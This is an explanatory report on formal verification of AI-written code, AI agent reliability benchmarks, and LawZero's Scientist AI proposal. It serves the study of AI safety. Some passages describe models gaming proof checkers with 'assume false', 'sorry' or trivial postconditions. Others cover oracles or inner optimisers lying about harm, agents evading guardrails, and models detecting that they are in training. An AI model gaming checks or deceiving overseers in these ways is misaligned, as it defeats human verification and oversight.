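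Researchers later tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and reported 325 bugs. The few in CompCert were in parts that the proof did not cover or in its model of the hardware. After six years of processor time, they had found no case in which the verified part produced wrong code.

### Attacking a verified helicopter

The US military research agency DARPA tested whether such proofs would stop real attackers. Its HACMS programme worked on several vehicles, including a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two people. Fisher and her coauthors report that, at the start of the programme, a Red Team of professional hackers took control of the quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator and crashed the operator's computer.

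Over the next 16 months, researchers rebuilt the quadcopter's software with about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. They proved that it was free of memory errors, which attackers often exploit, and that it dropped any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials. The Red Team then had six weeks and access to all the source code but could not break in.

In the second phase, both aircraft used seL4 to separate verified, security-critical code from an ordinary Linux system that ran a camera application. The Red Team received full administrator rights over the Linux system, as if a break-in had already succeeded. They could destroy the camera application, even while the quadcopter was flying, but they could not escape their partition or disrupt the flight. In the third phase, a verified program kept the helicopter inside a permitted area, even when a disloyal maintenance worker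 loaded malware or a camera came with malware already installed.

These results are strong because the attackers knew the whole design and chose their own methods. However, the programme assumed that the hardware was correct and excluded physical attacks. The engineers also verified only the most important code. Fisher and colleagues recommend this selective approach. They also advise against trying to verify existing programs, because it is easier to write a program and its proof together.

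### How far AI has changed the cost

Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), two researchers at MIT, succeeded without following the second piece of advice. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, they verified xv6, a small Unix-like kernel that students use, with almost no changes to its code. Agents running Anthropic's Claude Code helped write the proofs, which total 1.6 million lines of Rocq. The work took 102 days, including the time to develop the method, and uncovered 11 bugs in the kernel. The table compares this project with earlier ones that Fisher and colleagues list.

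| System | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Proof lines per code line | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 kernel, by 2017 | 10,000 | 480,000 | 48 | 13 person-years, plus 9 on tools |
| CertiKOS, which runs other operating systems | 2,000 | 18,500 | 9 | 1 person-year |
| SHA-256/HMAC, which authenticates messages | 407 | 14,400 | 35 | not given |
| RockSalt, which isolates code in a browser | 100 | 10,000 | 100 | under 2 person-years |
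| xv6 kernel, with AI | 6,657 | 1,600,000 | 240 | 102 days |

Even if both researchers worked on xv6 full-time, they spent less than seven person-months on it, while the seL4 proof alone took 11 person-years. The xv6 proof is far longer per line of code than the seL4 proof, partly because it covers the exact bytes that the processor runs and details such as power failures. Nobody has to read the proof, but people still did the design. Kaashoek and Zeldovich planned the method in detail, and their prompts were about three times as long as the text of their paper.

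The main theorem limits what the system can print on the screen. If a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a list of errors. The theorem covers several other commands and holds for every possible timing of the processor's eight cores. It does not require the system to print anything, so a kernel that froze would satisfy it. To check for this, Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran the system and watched it respond. The theorem also does not rule out one program leaking data to another, whereas a later seL4 proof does. The saving in labour is real, but the two kernels do not have equivalent guarantees.

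Smaller projects show a similar reduction in human labor. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* reports that AI translated 1,276 statements in a textbook from Rocq to Lean, with proofs that the translations were correct. This took about two person-days, while the company estimates that translating by hand would have taken 2.75 person-years. The company had to define a correct translation only once and could then check every statement automatically, but few programming tasks have a specification that is so easy to reuse.

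De Moura, Lean's chief architect, describes a general-purpose AI that converted zlib, a widely used compression library, to Lean and proved the result correct. The theorem in *AI is rewriting the world's software. Who checks the math?* is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. The new library also passed zlib's ordinary tests, which is useful because two functions that left the data unchanged would satisfy the theorem too.

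Companies already depend on verified software. A Lean (2026) presentation lists SampCert, which adds random noise to statistics to protect people's privacy and runs in an Amazon cloud service. Its guarantee is in routine use, the highest maturity level. AI-written proofs have also reached production code. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) translate existing cryptographic programs from Rust to Lean, then have AI provers complete the proofs. People wrote the programs, but the proof work is at the third maturity level, shown on a realistic system. Much of this work still involves experts. Galois, a company that specialises in formal methods, found in *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* that Claude Code was surprisingly good at proofs but still needed a human "project manager".

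### Benchmarks by language and model

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave nine models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs that they met the specifications. At least one model succeeded on 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks. The researchers attribute the low Lean score mostly to training data, which contained much more Lean mathematics than Lean software. The table gives the best single model for each language.

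| Benchmark | Language | What the model receives | Model | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vericoding, 2025 | Dafny | Specification | Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.5% |
| Vericoding, 2025 | Verus | Specification | GPT-5 | 30.9% |
| Vericoding, 2025 | Lean | Specification | GPT-5 | 17.9% |
| DafnyBench, 2024 | Dafny | Specification and program | Claude Opus 3 | 68% |
| DafnyBench, 2025 | Dafny | Specification and program | Claude Opus 4.1 | 89% |
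| VeriContest, May 2026 | Verus | Specification and program | GPT-5.5 | 14% |
| VeriContest, LeetCode problems, 2026 | Verus | Description in English | GPT-5.5 | 5.5% |

Models solve many more tasks when they can see the verifier's error messages and try again. In *AxDafny* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 55% of DafnyBench at the first attempt and 89% with up to 15 rounds of repair. *P³* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 plan the program and its proof together. The model solved 75% and 48% of the tasks on two Lean benchmarks that ask for single functions, and 22% on a third that takes its tasks from whole software libraries.

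VeriContest has 946 programming-contest problems in Rust. GPT-5.5 wrote correct programs for 92% of them, so proofs were the bottleneck in May. In October, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reported solving the benchmark. But VeriContest's problems come with expert-reviewed specifications. When a model had to start from the English description alone, the best published result on the LeetCode problems was 5.5% until *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reported 7.8%.

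### Why software is harder than mathematics

AI's mathematical results are further evidence that it can find difficult proofs. In September 2026 Anthropic formalised the whole proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, which "hardly caused a stir", according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). According to Lean's timeline, GPT-6 Astra helped prove a new bound of 186 on gaps between prime numbers, and this result also has a Lean proof.

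The properties to be proved about software can rarely be stated as briefly as Fermat's Last Theorem, which fits on one line and whose Lean version any mathematician can confirm states the same thing. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, most of the human work went into the statements and definitions, which people reviewed over dozens of rounds. A reviewer may have to read a thousand lines of Lean for a complete cryptographic protocol, but that was still much easier than checking the original arguments by hand.

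For everyday software, the user may not have decided what they want. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to "remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. This could mean keeping a single 2, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or removing every number that occurs more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. A model will pick one reading, and the code will look right either way.

Lahiri calls the task of turning such requests into checkable specifications "intent formalisation". The specification can be a few examples with their correct outputs, conditions that the program checks as it runs, or full postconditions for a verifier like Dafny. The most complete specifications allow a tool to generate the program from them. One such tool has produced verified code for reading 20 standard network formats.

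Examples are often enough to settle an ambiguity. TiCoder, which Lahiri helped develop, generates several candidate programs and looks for inputs that make them give different outputs. If the user requests the elements that two lists share, TiCoder might ask whether 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. Answering "no" rules out every candidate that keeps repeats. In a small study of 15 professional developers working on benchmark problems, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder. The method cannot reveal a misreading of the request that all the candidates share.

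### Testing the specification

A proof checker cannot verify that a specification is the right one, but people can test the specification before anyone writes the program. Lahiri recommends checking that it accepts the known correct output for each test input and rejects deliberately corrupted outputs.

Given the input [3, 1, 2], the sorting function should return [1, 2, 3]. Three incorrect outputs are [1, 3, 2], [1, 1, 1] and the empty list. The first version of the specification accepts the correct output but rejects only [1, 3, 2] among the incorrect ones. With the multiset condition added, it rejects all three.

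The same method exposed a mistake in a Dafny specification that expert reviewers had labelled "strong". GPT-4 had written the specification for finding the elements that two lists share. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. But an empty result always satisfies this specification, because it doesn't require the result to include the shared elements. These tests depend on the quality of their examples, and the spoiled outputs should resemble mistakes that a person or an AI would make.

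Weak specifications are common. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of their successful solutions and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and a further 15% were poor translations from another language. Vempaty and colleagues found a more extreme case when they reproduced another group's system with Claude Opus 4.7. On a standard set of 164 short tasks, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition, so Dafny had confirmed that they would finish without certain errors but not that their answers were right. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to the separate specification. An acceptance rate therefore means little unless the researchers also report what the programs had to satisfy.

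Requiring a proper postcondition helps but does not solve the problem. Vempaty and colleagues' own system accepts a program only if its proof refers to the specification, but 11.5% of accepted programs on one benchmark and 14.8% on another failed hidden tests. If the tests and the tools were correct, the failed programs' specifications did not capture the problems' requirements.

AI can also choose what to prove. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes agents that studied three real codebases, wrote their own specifications and proved more than 1,200 theorems with almost no human work. The agents found real bugs in a drone autopilot. However, the number of theorems does not measure how much of the intended behaviour they cover.

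### Cheating and wrong assumptions

A model that has to satisfy a checker may find a way around it. Dafny lets programmers assume a statement without proving it. Anything follows from a false assumption, so a program that assumes "false" passes every check. Lean's "sorry" command leaves a gap in a proof. A model could also replace a difficult postcondition with "true". Bursuc and colleagues rejected answers that used such tricks and prevented models from changing the specification. These precautions are part of the trusted base, along with the checker.

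Models of hardware can be wrong too. While verifying xv6, Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the official formal description of the RISC-V processor design, which their proof relied on. They also assumed a particular order in which one core's changes to memory become visible to the others, so the theorem does not apply to processors that allow more reordering.

Sometimes the proof covers a model of the program rather than the program itself. Amazon's Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what, is an example. According to the Lean website, its developers prove security properties of a version written in Lean, then test the production code against it by running both on the same inputs and comparing the results.

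### Models that prove each answer

A model can also supply a proof with each answer instead of writing a verified program. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) call this a self-proving model in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*. The model gives an answer, then replies to questions from a verifier that people have written for that task. For every input, the probability that the verifier accepts any given wrong answer must be at most a small number *s*, whatever the model replies. The model's "verifiability", β, is the share of inputs for which the verifier accepts its answer, and is only an average over typical inputs. The model answers correctly at least β − *s* of the time.

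They tested the idea on greatest common divisors. For 30 and 42, the answer is 6. The proof is a pair of whole numbers, here 3 and −2, because 3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6. Any number that divides both 30 and 42 must also divide the left-hand side, so it divides 6 and cannot be larger than 6. The verifier only has to check this equation and confirm that 6 divides both numbers. No false proof can pass, so *s* is zero.

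A small transformer gave the right answer 99.8% of the time after ordinary training, but without proofs. After training on examples of valid proofs, it proved 60.3% of its answers. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model when the verifier accepted its proof, raised this to 78.3%. Training on proofs that included intermediate steps gave the highest rate, 96%. That model answered 98.6% of the questions correctly, so a few correct answers lacked a valid proof. A user would have to reject those answers or ask again.

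This guarantee is stronger than the statistical ones because it covers the particular answer the user received. But Amit and colleagues trained a separate model for a single task, which puts the result at the second maturity level. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) also points out that people must design each verifier by hand. They can do so only for questions whose correct answers they can define.

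### A guarantee about the program, not the AI

A valid proof covers the program or answer an AI system produced. It does not show that the system is honest or that its next program will be safe. A coding agent also runs commands and opens files while it works, and a proof about the finished program does not limit those actions.

The proof also covers only the properties in the specification. Suppose an AI system wrote a new kernel and hid a channel in it that let one program read another's data. A theorem like the one for xv6 would not rule this out, because it does not cover leaks between programs. The checker would reject the kernel only if someone had written a ban on such leaks into the specification, as the seL4 team did.

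## Scientist AI: a predictor designed to have no goals

A machine-checked proof can show that a program is correct even if the AI system that wrote it is dishonest. Yoshua Bengio instead wants to make the AI system itself honest. In June 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build Scientist AI, which would estimate how likely statements are to be true and have no preference about the effects of its estimates. In an interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he compares it to a climate model, which gives the same forecast whether or not people react to it stupidly.

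*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), LawZero's non-technical overview, describes agency as a mix of a system's available actions, goals and intelligence. Scientist AI would have plenty of intelligence, few available actions and no goals. Today's language models learn first to imitate people, who have goals, and then to give answers that people reward. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that both steps can give a model goals that nobody chose. It proposes a different training method and argues mathematically that this method would rarely produce a dangerous system.

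### Recording who said what

Scientist AI would learn from much the same text as a language model, but a program would first rewrite that text as records of who said what, called communication acts. "The Earth is flat" might become "The Flat Earth Society claimed in 2025 that the Earth is flat", which is true even though the original statement is false. Bengio and colleagues use the plain form "X", with no speaker attached, only for direct measurements, program outputs, proved statements, and hypotheses whose truth the system has to estimate.

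The difference matters most when many people repeat something false. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that if the internet filled up with claims that the Earth is flat, an ordinary model would start to repeat them, whereas Scientist AI would only learn more about the people making them. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, pointed out that current models mostly reject conspiracy theories. Bengio largely agreed but said they still absorb biases that most people share.

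### The Predictor and the Explainer

The central component, the Predictor, is a neural network that takes a statement *y* and context *x* and returns a probability, *Q*(*y* | *x*). It is trained to match the Bayesian posterior. Calculating a posterior starts with a prior, which gives every possible explanation of the world some probability and gives shorter explanations more. Each probability then rises or falls according to how well the explanation predicts the data.

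Suppose a company claims that its supplement prevents migraines, and the prior probability that it does is 10%. (The figures are invented.) Companies nearly always praise their products, so the chance of seeing this claim is 95% if the supplement works and 90% if it doesn't. The claim therefore raises the probability only to 10.5%, even though nobody has labelled it unreliable. A clinical trial then reports a benefit, which would happen 80% of the time if the supplement works and 5% if it doesn't. This raises the probability to 65%.

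No computer can consider every possible explanation, so a second component, the Explainer, proposes a few hidden causes that may be relevant to the question. For the company's claim, these might include the company's wish to sell and the supplement's real effect. The Predictor estimates the probability of each cause, and the system averages over several sets of causes to reach its answer. The system can show the user the causes it considered. For a quick answer, it can skip the Explainer and use the network's first estimate.

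Whenever a communication act asserts X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among the possible causes. This trains the Predictor to use the plain form in subjects such as psychology and politics, where the data contain many claims but few verified facts. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that training still needs verified facts, such as mathematical proofs and program outputs, for the network to learn what the plain form means.

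Wiblin could imagine that lesson carrying over to psychology, or failing completely. Bengio expects any failure to produce probabilities far from 0 and 1, which would warn users that the system is unsure. But the network might learn to use the plain form for whatever educated people tend to say, which would be hard to notice in subjects where nobody has the right answers to check against. Bengio and colleagues treat the carry-over as an assumption that researchers need to test.

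### The guardrail

Ordinary code, called the scaffold, would pass questions to the Predictor and decide whether to release the answers. Before releasing an answer, it would have the Predictor estimate the probability of a specified harm with and without that answer. This guardrail would withhold any answer that added too much risk.

Bengio and colleagues measure added risk in log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). If the probability of harm is 1 in 10,000 without the answer and 1 in 1,000 with it, the log-odds rise by about 2.3. A guardrail with a limit of 0.5 would withhold that answer. When the probabilities are small, the rise depends on the ratio between them, so an increase from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 counts the same, unless it falls below a floor the designers set.

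The harm can be described in ordinary language. Guaranteed safe AI would ideally use a formal definition, which Bengio considers essentially impossible to write where people and society are involved. If the description has several readings, the posterior should spread its probability over all of them, so that even one dangerous reading raises the estimated probability of harm. People still have to choose the harms and the acceptable level of risk. The rule also assumes that giving no output is safe, so it has the same problem as the power-grid gatekeeper during a storm.

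An answer can also change the facts it describes. If voters trust an AI's election forecast, either candidate might win because the AI predicted it, so a system free to choose between the two forecasts could decide who wins. The scaffold therefore estimates what would happen if it released a particular forecast, and looks for one that would still be correct after release. If there are several, it chooses between them by written rules that people can audit. Fornasiere and colleagues note that getting accurate answers to such what-if questions is still an open problem.

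### Consequence invariance

The guardrail relies on the Predictor's own estimates of harm, so it is useless if those estimates are dishonest. The main protection against this is consequence invariance, which means that nothing in training may reward, penalise or select a Predictor because of what happens when people use its answers.

Researchers have long considered building an "oracle" that only answers questions. Bengio argues that an oracle trained to make accurate predictions for the rest of its existence could gain by lying now if the lie later brought it more computing power or made the world easier to predict, and a world without people would be very easy to predict. The Predictor would instead learn to explain a fixed set of past data. It could still forecast the effects of its own answers, but training would never favour one effect over another.

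Developers could add later events to the data for a new Predictor, but they could not choose between versions based on how well each had performed in use. This rule would be hard to keep, since companies routinely replace models that disappoint their users.

The formal definition uses shuffles of the future. A shuffle σ swaps possible futures with one another but leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. A Predictor is consequence-invariant if

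*Q*(*y* | *x*) = *Q*(σ*y* | σ*x*)

for every shuffle, which means that swapping the futures in a question never changes the answer. Bengio and colleagues prove that the Bayesian posterior has this property. A half-trained network will not have it, because its errors are lopsided, so they require invariance only of the training process. If training turns Predictor A into Predictor B with some probability, it must turn the shuffled A into the shuffled B with the same probability. They concede that this is difficult to test from a system's behaviour.

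### Steering a random walk

Bengio and colleagues illustrate what the definition rules out with a marker that moves one step left or right along a number line. The probability that it moves right equals the Predictor's published forecast, limited to between 25% and 75%. Any forecast in that range is self-fulfilling, so the Predictor could steer the marker while remaining perfectly accurate. It could bring the marker to +10 by forecasting 75% whenever the marker is left of +10 and 25% whenever it is to the right.

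Swapping left and right is a shuffle, so an invariant Predictor has to treat mirror-image positions in mirror-image ways. If *b*(*z*) is the forecast at position *z* minus one half, then

*b*(−*z*) = −*b*(*z*).

Steering the marker to +10 breaks this rule because it requires a forecast of 75% at both +5 and −5. Under the rule, if the forecast at +5 is 75%, the forecast at −5 must be 25%. So if the Predictor pulls the marker towards +10 on one side of zero, it must pull it equally hard towards −10 on the other side.

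Bengio and colleagues acknowledge two limits. Zero is its own mirror image, so a Predictor may always push the marker towards zero. The protection also depends on how many symmetries a situation has and whether the Predictor's questions can express them. They have not analysed either factor. If the positions in the example instead formed a ring and the marker started at a random one, no position would be special, so an invariant Predictor could not steer towards any particular one.

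Real dangers may be more like zero than like a point on the ring. For example, it is hard to identify an equally likely mirror image of people losing control of an AI system.

### The bound on dangerous Predictors

Fornasiere and colleagues argue that a randomly initialised network has no lasting goals, because pursuing one takes many coordinated choices. The posterior that training is meant to reach has none either. But training might produce a dangerous Predictor along the way, or stop at one.

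Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with withholding every answer. They prove that at every step of training

P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Both terms compare Predictors with similar loss, where loss measures how far a Predictor's answers are from the posterior. If all the networks that random initialisation could produce are sorted into narrow bands by loss, R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band. C_bad is the largest factor by which training increases the dangerous share within a band.

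The proof is a few lines of algebra. The dangerous share of a band starts at R_shell or less and grows by a factor of at most C_bad, so it never exceeds R_shell × C_bad. The share across all bands is an average of these shares, so it can't exceed that product either.

If R_shell is 10⁻¹² and C_bad is 10³ (both invented values), the probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most 10⁻⁹. If training instead multiplies the dangerous share by 10¹⁰, the bound is 1%, which is far too high for a catastrophe. The inequality would hold even for a training method that always produced dangerous Predictors, because C_bad would then be 10¹² and the bound 100%. The theorem is therefore reassuring only to the extent that there are good reasons to think both numbers are small, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate either one directly in practice.

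### Are dangerous Predictors rare?

Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In one example, the Predictor acts as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To let the chatbot harm 100 healthy users over 100 critical turns each, the Predictor must wrongly approve 10,000 replies. If 1% of the Predictors in a band make each error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all of them is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

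The theorem does not assume that errors are independent, which would be unrealistic because networks learn general patterns. One bad pattern, such as treating flattery as harmless, could cause all 10,000 errors at once. Bengio and colleagues count such a systematic error as dangerous, so if 1% of Predictors learned that pattern, the dangerous share would be 1%. They expect such errors to be rare because they would tend to conflict with the Predictor's other answers, which training pushes to be consistent.

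Bengio and colleagues also offer a geometric argument, which treats a Predictor's errors as a random direction in a space with roughly one dimension per question. If 10 of 1,000 dimensions matter for some harm, they account for 1% of the total squared error on average. The probability that they account for at least half of it is below 10⁻³⁵⁰. This calculation assumes that all directions are equally likely. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous Predictors could be much more common if the loss barely penalises the harmful errors.

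### Does training make them common?

The rarity of dangerous Predictors before training means little by itself, because training is extremely good at finding rare networks. Practically no random network writes fluent French, but training reliably produces ones that do. Bengio and colleagues answer that training finds fluent networks because fluency lowers the loss, which danger does not do. Comparing only Predictors with similar loss removes this effect of ordinary learning. Consequence invariance gives training no signal about harm, so among these Predictors, training could favour dangerous ones only if danger happened to be linked to something training does respond to, such as the slope of the loss.

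This is plausible but unproved. It could fail, for example, if the network develops an inner optimiser, a planning process that arises because planning helps it predict. If planning lowers the loss and tends to bring goals with it, dangerous Predictors might be common among the most accurate ones, and the bound would be large. Bengio and colleagues reply that an inner optimiser would still need to produce a coordinated pattern of wrong harm estimates, which training penalises. That reply is strongest if the pattern raises the loss substantially, but a few well-placed errors might add very little to it.

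Researchers could test the claim by training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones with similar loss. Finding many would show that R_shell is not small, but a search that found none would not confirm the claim. Simply sampling random networks would not work either, because they almost never predict well enough to fall in the relevant bands. Bengio and colleagues suggest adapting methods that physicists use to estimate how many states of a system have a given energy.

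### What the bound leaves out

Even a tiny bound would address only the risk that the Predictor develops goals of its own. Bengio and colleagues exclude the misuse of an honest Predictor, errors caused by too little data or computing power, and agents built on top of the Predictor. They also exclude hostile inputs, rigged training data and groups of interacting Predictors. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the nonprofit LawZero's announcement of the paper, describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

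The definition of danger also uses the posterior's estimate of harm rather than actual harm, so a Predictor that helps people make a toxic chemical can count as safe if nothing in the data suggests the chemical is toxic. Because the guardrail checks one answer at a time, it can also miss small risks that add up. Even with a perfect Predictor, designers have to show separately that thousands of individually acceptable answers would not be dangerous together.

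### The earlier Bayesian oracle bound

An earlier paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), does bound the real probability of harm, but under a strong assumption. It considers a guardrail that keeps a list of theories about the world and updates their probabilities as data arrive. One theory on the list, *i*\*, is true, but the guardrail cannot identify it.

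The proof uses the same reasoning as the gambler who plays only fair games. If *i*\* generates the data, the quantity 1/P(*i*\* | data) does not rise on average. It starts at 1/P(*i*\*), where P(*i*\*) is the true theory's prior probability, so the chance that it ever grows by a factor of more than 1/δ is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore,

P(*i*\* | data) ≥ δP(*i*\*)

at all times. If the true theory's prior probability is 1% and δ is 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that its probability never falls below 0.05%.

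The guardrail can then use the highest probability of harm predicted by any theory that has a probability of, say, 0.04% or more. As long as the true theory is among them, the real risk cannot be higher than this estimate. Suppose a theory with a probability of 0.1% gives an action a 30% chance of causing harm, while all the others give it none. Averaging over the theories would put the risk at 0.03%, but this guardrail would use the 30% estimate and block the action.

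This version of the bound requires the true theory to be on the list, but unlike conformal prediction, it does not require new cases to resemble old ones. The critique *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* points out that the bound offers no partial protection if the true theory is missing. Checking that the theory is on the list would mean checking that the system's world model is adequate, which is the problem the bound was supposed to solve.

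Users also need some idea of the true theory's prior probability. If the list of theories is very long, this could be one in a billion. The threshold would then be so low that the guardrail would have to account for absurd theories, and it might block almost everything.

### Approximating the posterior

The 2026 design allows any theory that someone could express in words, mathematics or code. This makes it more plausible that the true theory is included, but makes exact calculation infeasible. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this, and their accuracy guarantees hold only with enough data and computing power. They prove that it becomes vanishingly rare for the Predictor to express high confidence that the posterior does not support. However, the proof assumes most of what a user would want to know, namely that the Predictor converges to the posterior.

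For a Predictor that still falls well short of the ideal, the paper recommends safety margins and withholding answers when uncertainty is high. Setting the margins requires knowing how large the Predictor's errors are. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he has a method for training the network to estimate the size of its errors, but the paper leaves the problem to future work.

### Knowledge that stays hidden

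A network may contain information that its answers do not reveal. For example, it might represent the truth internally but give the answer a person would give, because its training rewarded that. AI safety researchers call the problem of extracting such information "eliciting latent knowledge".

Scientist AI is supposed to make this easier because its hidden causes are ordinary sentences, which a user can ask about directly in the plain form. The probabilities of those causes also feed into the answer, so an explanation that doesn't support its conclusion increases the loss. But Bengio and colleagues concede that information the network cannot express in words might stay hidden. An inner optimiser could then produce reasonable explanations while distorting the estimates of harm. They rely on the C_bad × R_shell bound to make this unlikely.

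### Turning the Predictor into an agent

People can also add goals on purpose. A program can query the Predictor for the action most likely to achieve a goal, then take that action. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* concludes that no theorem about training can guarantee that the finished system has no goals, and that keeping them out is a matter of governance.

Bengio wants to build a safe agent by training one network both to choose actions and to judge their harm, so that the part that chooses does not learn to exploit mistakes made by the part that judges. He expects similar mathematics to cover this agent, but the July paper does not include it.

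LawZero's first planned product is a guardrail for other companies' agents, and LawZero will not control how those companies train them. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the completely adversarial case, in which an agent is trained to get past an imperfect guardrail, is "hopeless" because the agent will always find a way. He presents the product as a way to reduce risk and gain time until the safe agent is ready.

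### Can it compete?

A system that learns only from past data cannot run its own experiments, and some critics think that working out causes requires acting. Bengio replies that the Predictor can learn from records of what people and AI agents did and what happened next. A separate program could also use the Predictor's estimates to choose the most informative new experiment, subject to the guardrail. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier proposal for Scientist AI, lists research on how to build even smarter AI safely among Scientist AI's uses.

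Bengio expects training to cost about as much as for an ordinary model, since the design can use the same kinds of network and the same raw text. A company that used a full-size Scientist AI to monitor its own agent would pay for two models. Bengio also thinks Scientist AI could be more capable, because causal explanations should be more reliable in unfamiliar conditions. Wiblin doubted this because, if it were true, companies would presumably be investing in the idea. Bengio answered that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that fierce competition keeps companies focused on small changes to their current methods. No published experiment supports either view.

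The mathematical guarantee requires training from scratch, because the argument starts from a randomly initialized network. LawZero plans to train only small models this way, with fewer than about 10 billion parameters. Bengio estimates that a full-scale model would cost billions of dollars, and LawZero started with about $40 million in donations. Fine-tuning an existing language model is far cheaper but does not provide the guarantee. Companies already sell highly capable agents, so the fine-tuned version is more likely to be ready in time to affect them.

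### What LawZero has built so far

In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio reports simulations that agreed with the theory behind the Bayesian oracle bound, in toy settings small enough for exact calculation. This puts the bound at the second maturity level, which is for results shown on small examples.

LawZero's research page also lists an experiment on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. For one sentence in a text, the researchers switched off some of the model's internal numerical values or added noise to them. The models could often identify the affected sentence with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes switch off values in this way during training, so a model might be able to detect this and infer that it is in training. The result is relevant to how well a model could hide its goals, but the experiment did not test Scientist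 AI.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* reports no experiments but suggests tests, such as whether a Predictor gives consistent answers to paraphrases and whether it distinguishes "X" from "someone claimed X". LawZero also plans to compare a small model trained from scratch with an ordinary model of the same size, and to measure whether fine-tuning larger models makes them less deceptive. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that most of the open models LawZero tried did worse on standard benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on anything, probably because their developers had trained them too closely to those benchmarks. This makes it hard to tell whether the new method reduces capability.

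LawZero has not published a working program for rewriting the text, a Predictor or Explainer trained by the full method, or a test of the guardrail on a real agent. Scientist AI is therefore at the lowest maturity level, argued on paper. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the core components at scale. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

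## Why reliability research is said to be underfunded

LawZero is far from having enough money to train a full-scale Scientist AI, and many people who work on AI safety think the whole field is short of money. They argue that AI is becoming capable much faster than it is becoming reliable, that most of the money goes to capability, and that companies will not correct this on their own. They conclude that governments and charities should pay for more reliability research. Such research also includes better tests and better training, so anyone who wants the money spent on formal guarantees needs a further argument.

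### Measuring reliability apart from accuracy

The most detailed evidence of a lag comes from Rabanser and colleagues, who tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models were tested on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 research tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent can issue refunds and change bookings. The researchers used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because an earlier study had found mistakes in the other 24.

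They ran every task five times. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, and changed details such as date formats. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100. Twelve measures summarise the results, in four groups:

- Consistency: whether repeated runs give the same outcome, by similar steps and at a similar cost.
- Robustness: how much of its accuracy the agent keeps when the wording, tools or data formats change.
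- Predictability: whether the agent's confidence matches its success.
- Safety: how often the agent breaks rules, and how much harm this could do.

The researchers tried to make these measures independent of accuracy. For consistency of outcomes, each task scores (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. Suppose two agents both succeed in 60% of runs. One always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest, so it scores 1 on every task. The other has a 60% chance of solving each task, so it scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04. An employer could give the first agent only the tasks it can do, but the second would be unreliable on every task.

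Overall reliability improved only slightly over the two years, mostly on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents often failed tasks they had solved in another run. They tended to choose similar actions each time but in a different order. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Most models handled broken tools well, but several did much worse on GAIA when the instructions were rephrased.

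Newer models did break fewer rules, and their average confidence came closer to their actual success rate. On GAIA, however, their confidence scores became no better at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail. A model that solves 70% of its tasks and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help a user decide which answers to check.

These results show a clear lag in consistency, but the overall score probably exaggerates the general problem. Two of the three robustness measures were already near their maximum for most models, so they had little room to rise. The score also deliberately excludes accuracy, so an agent whose accuracy climbs from 60% to 90% could show no gain in reliability, even though it fails a quarter as often and most users would call it more reliable. The study used only two benchmarks, with one agent program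 for each, and used an older AI model to judge rule-breaking.

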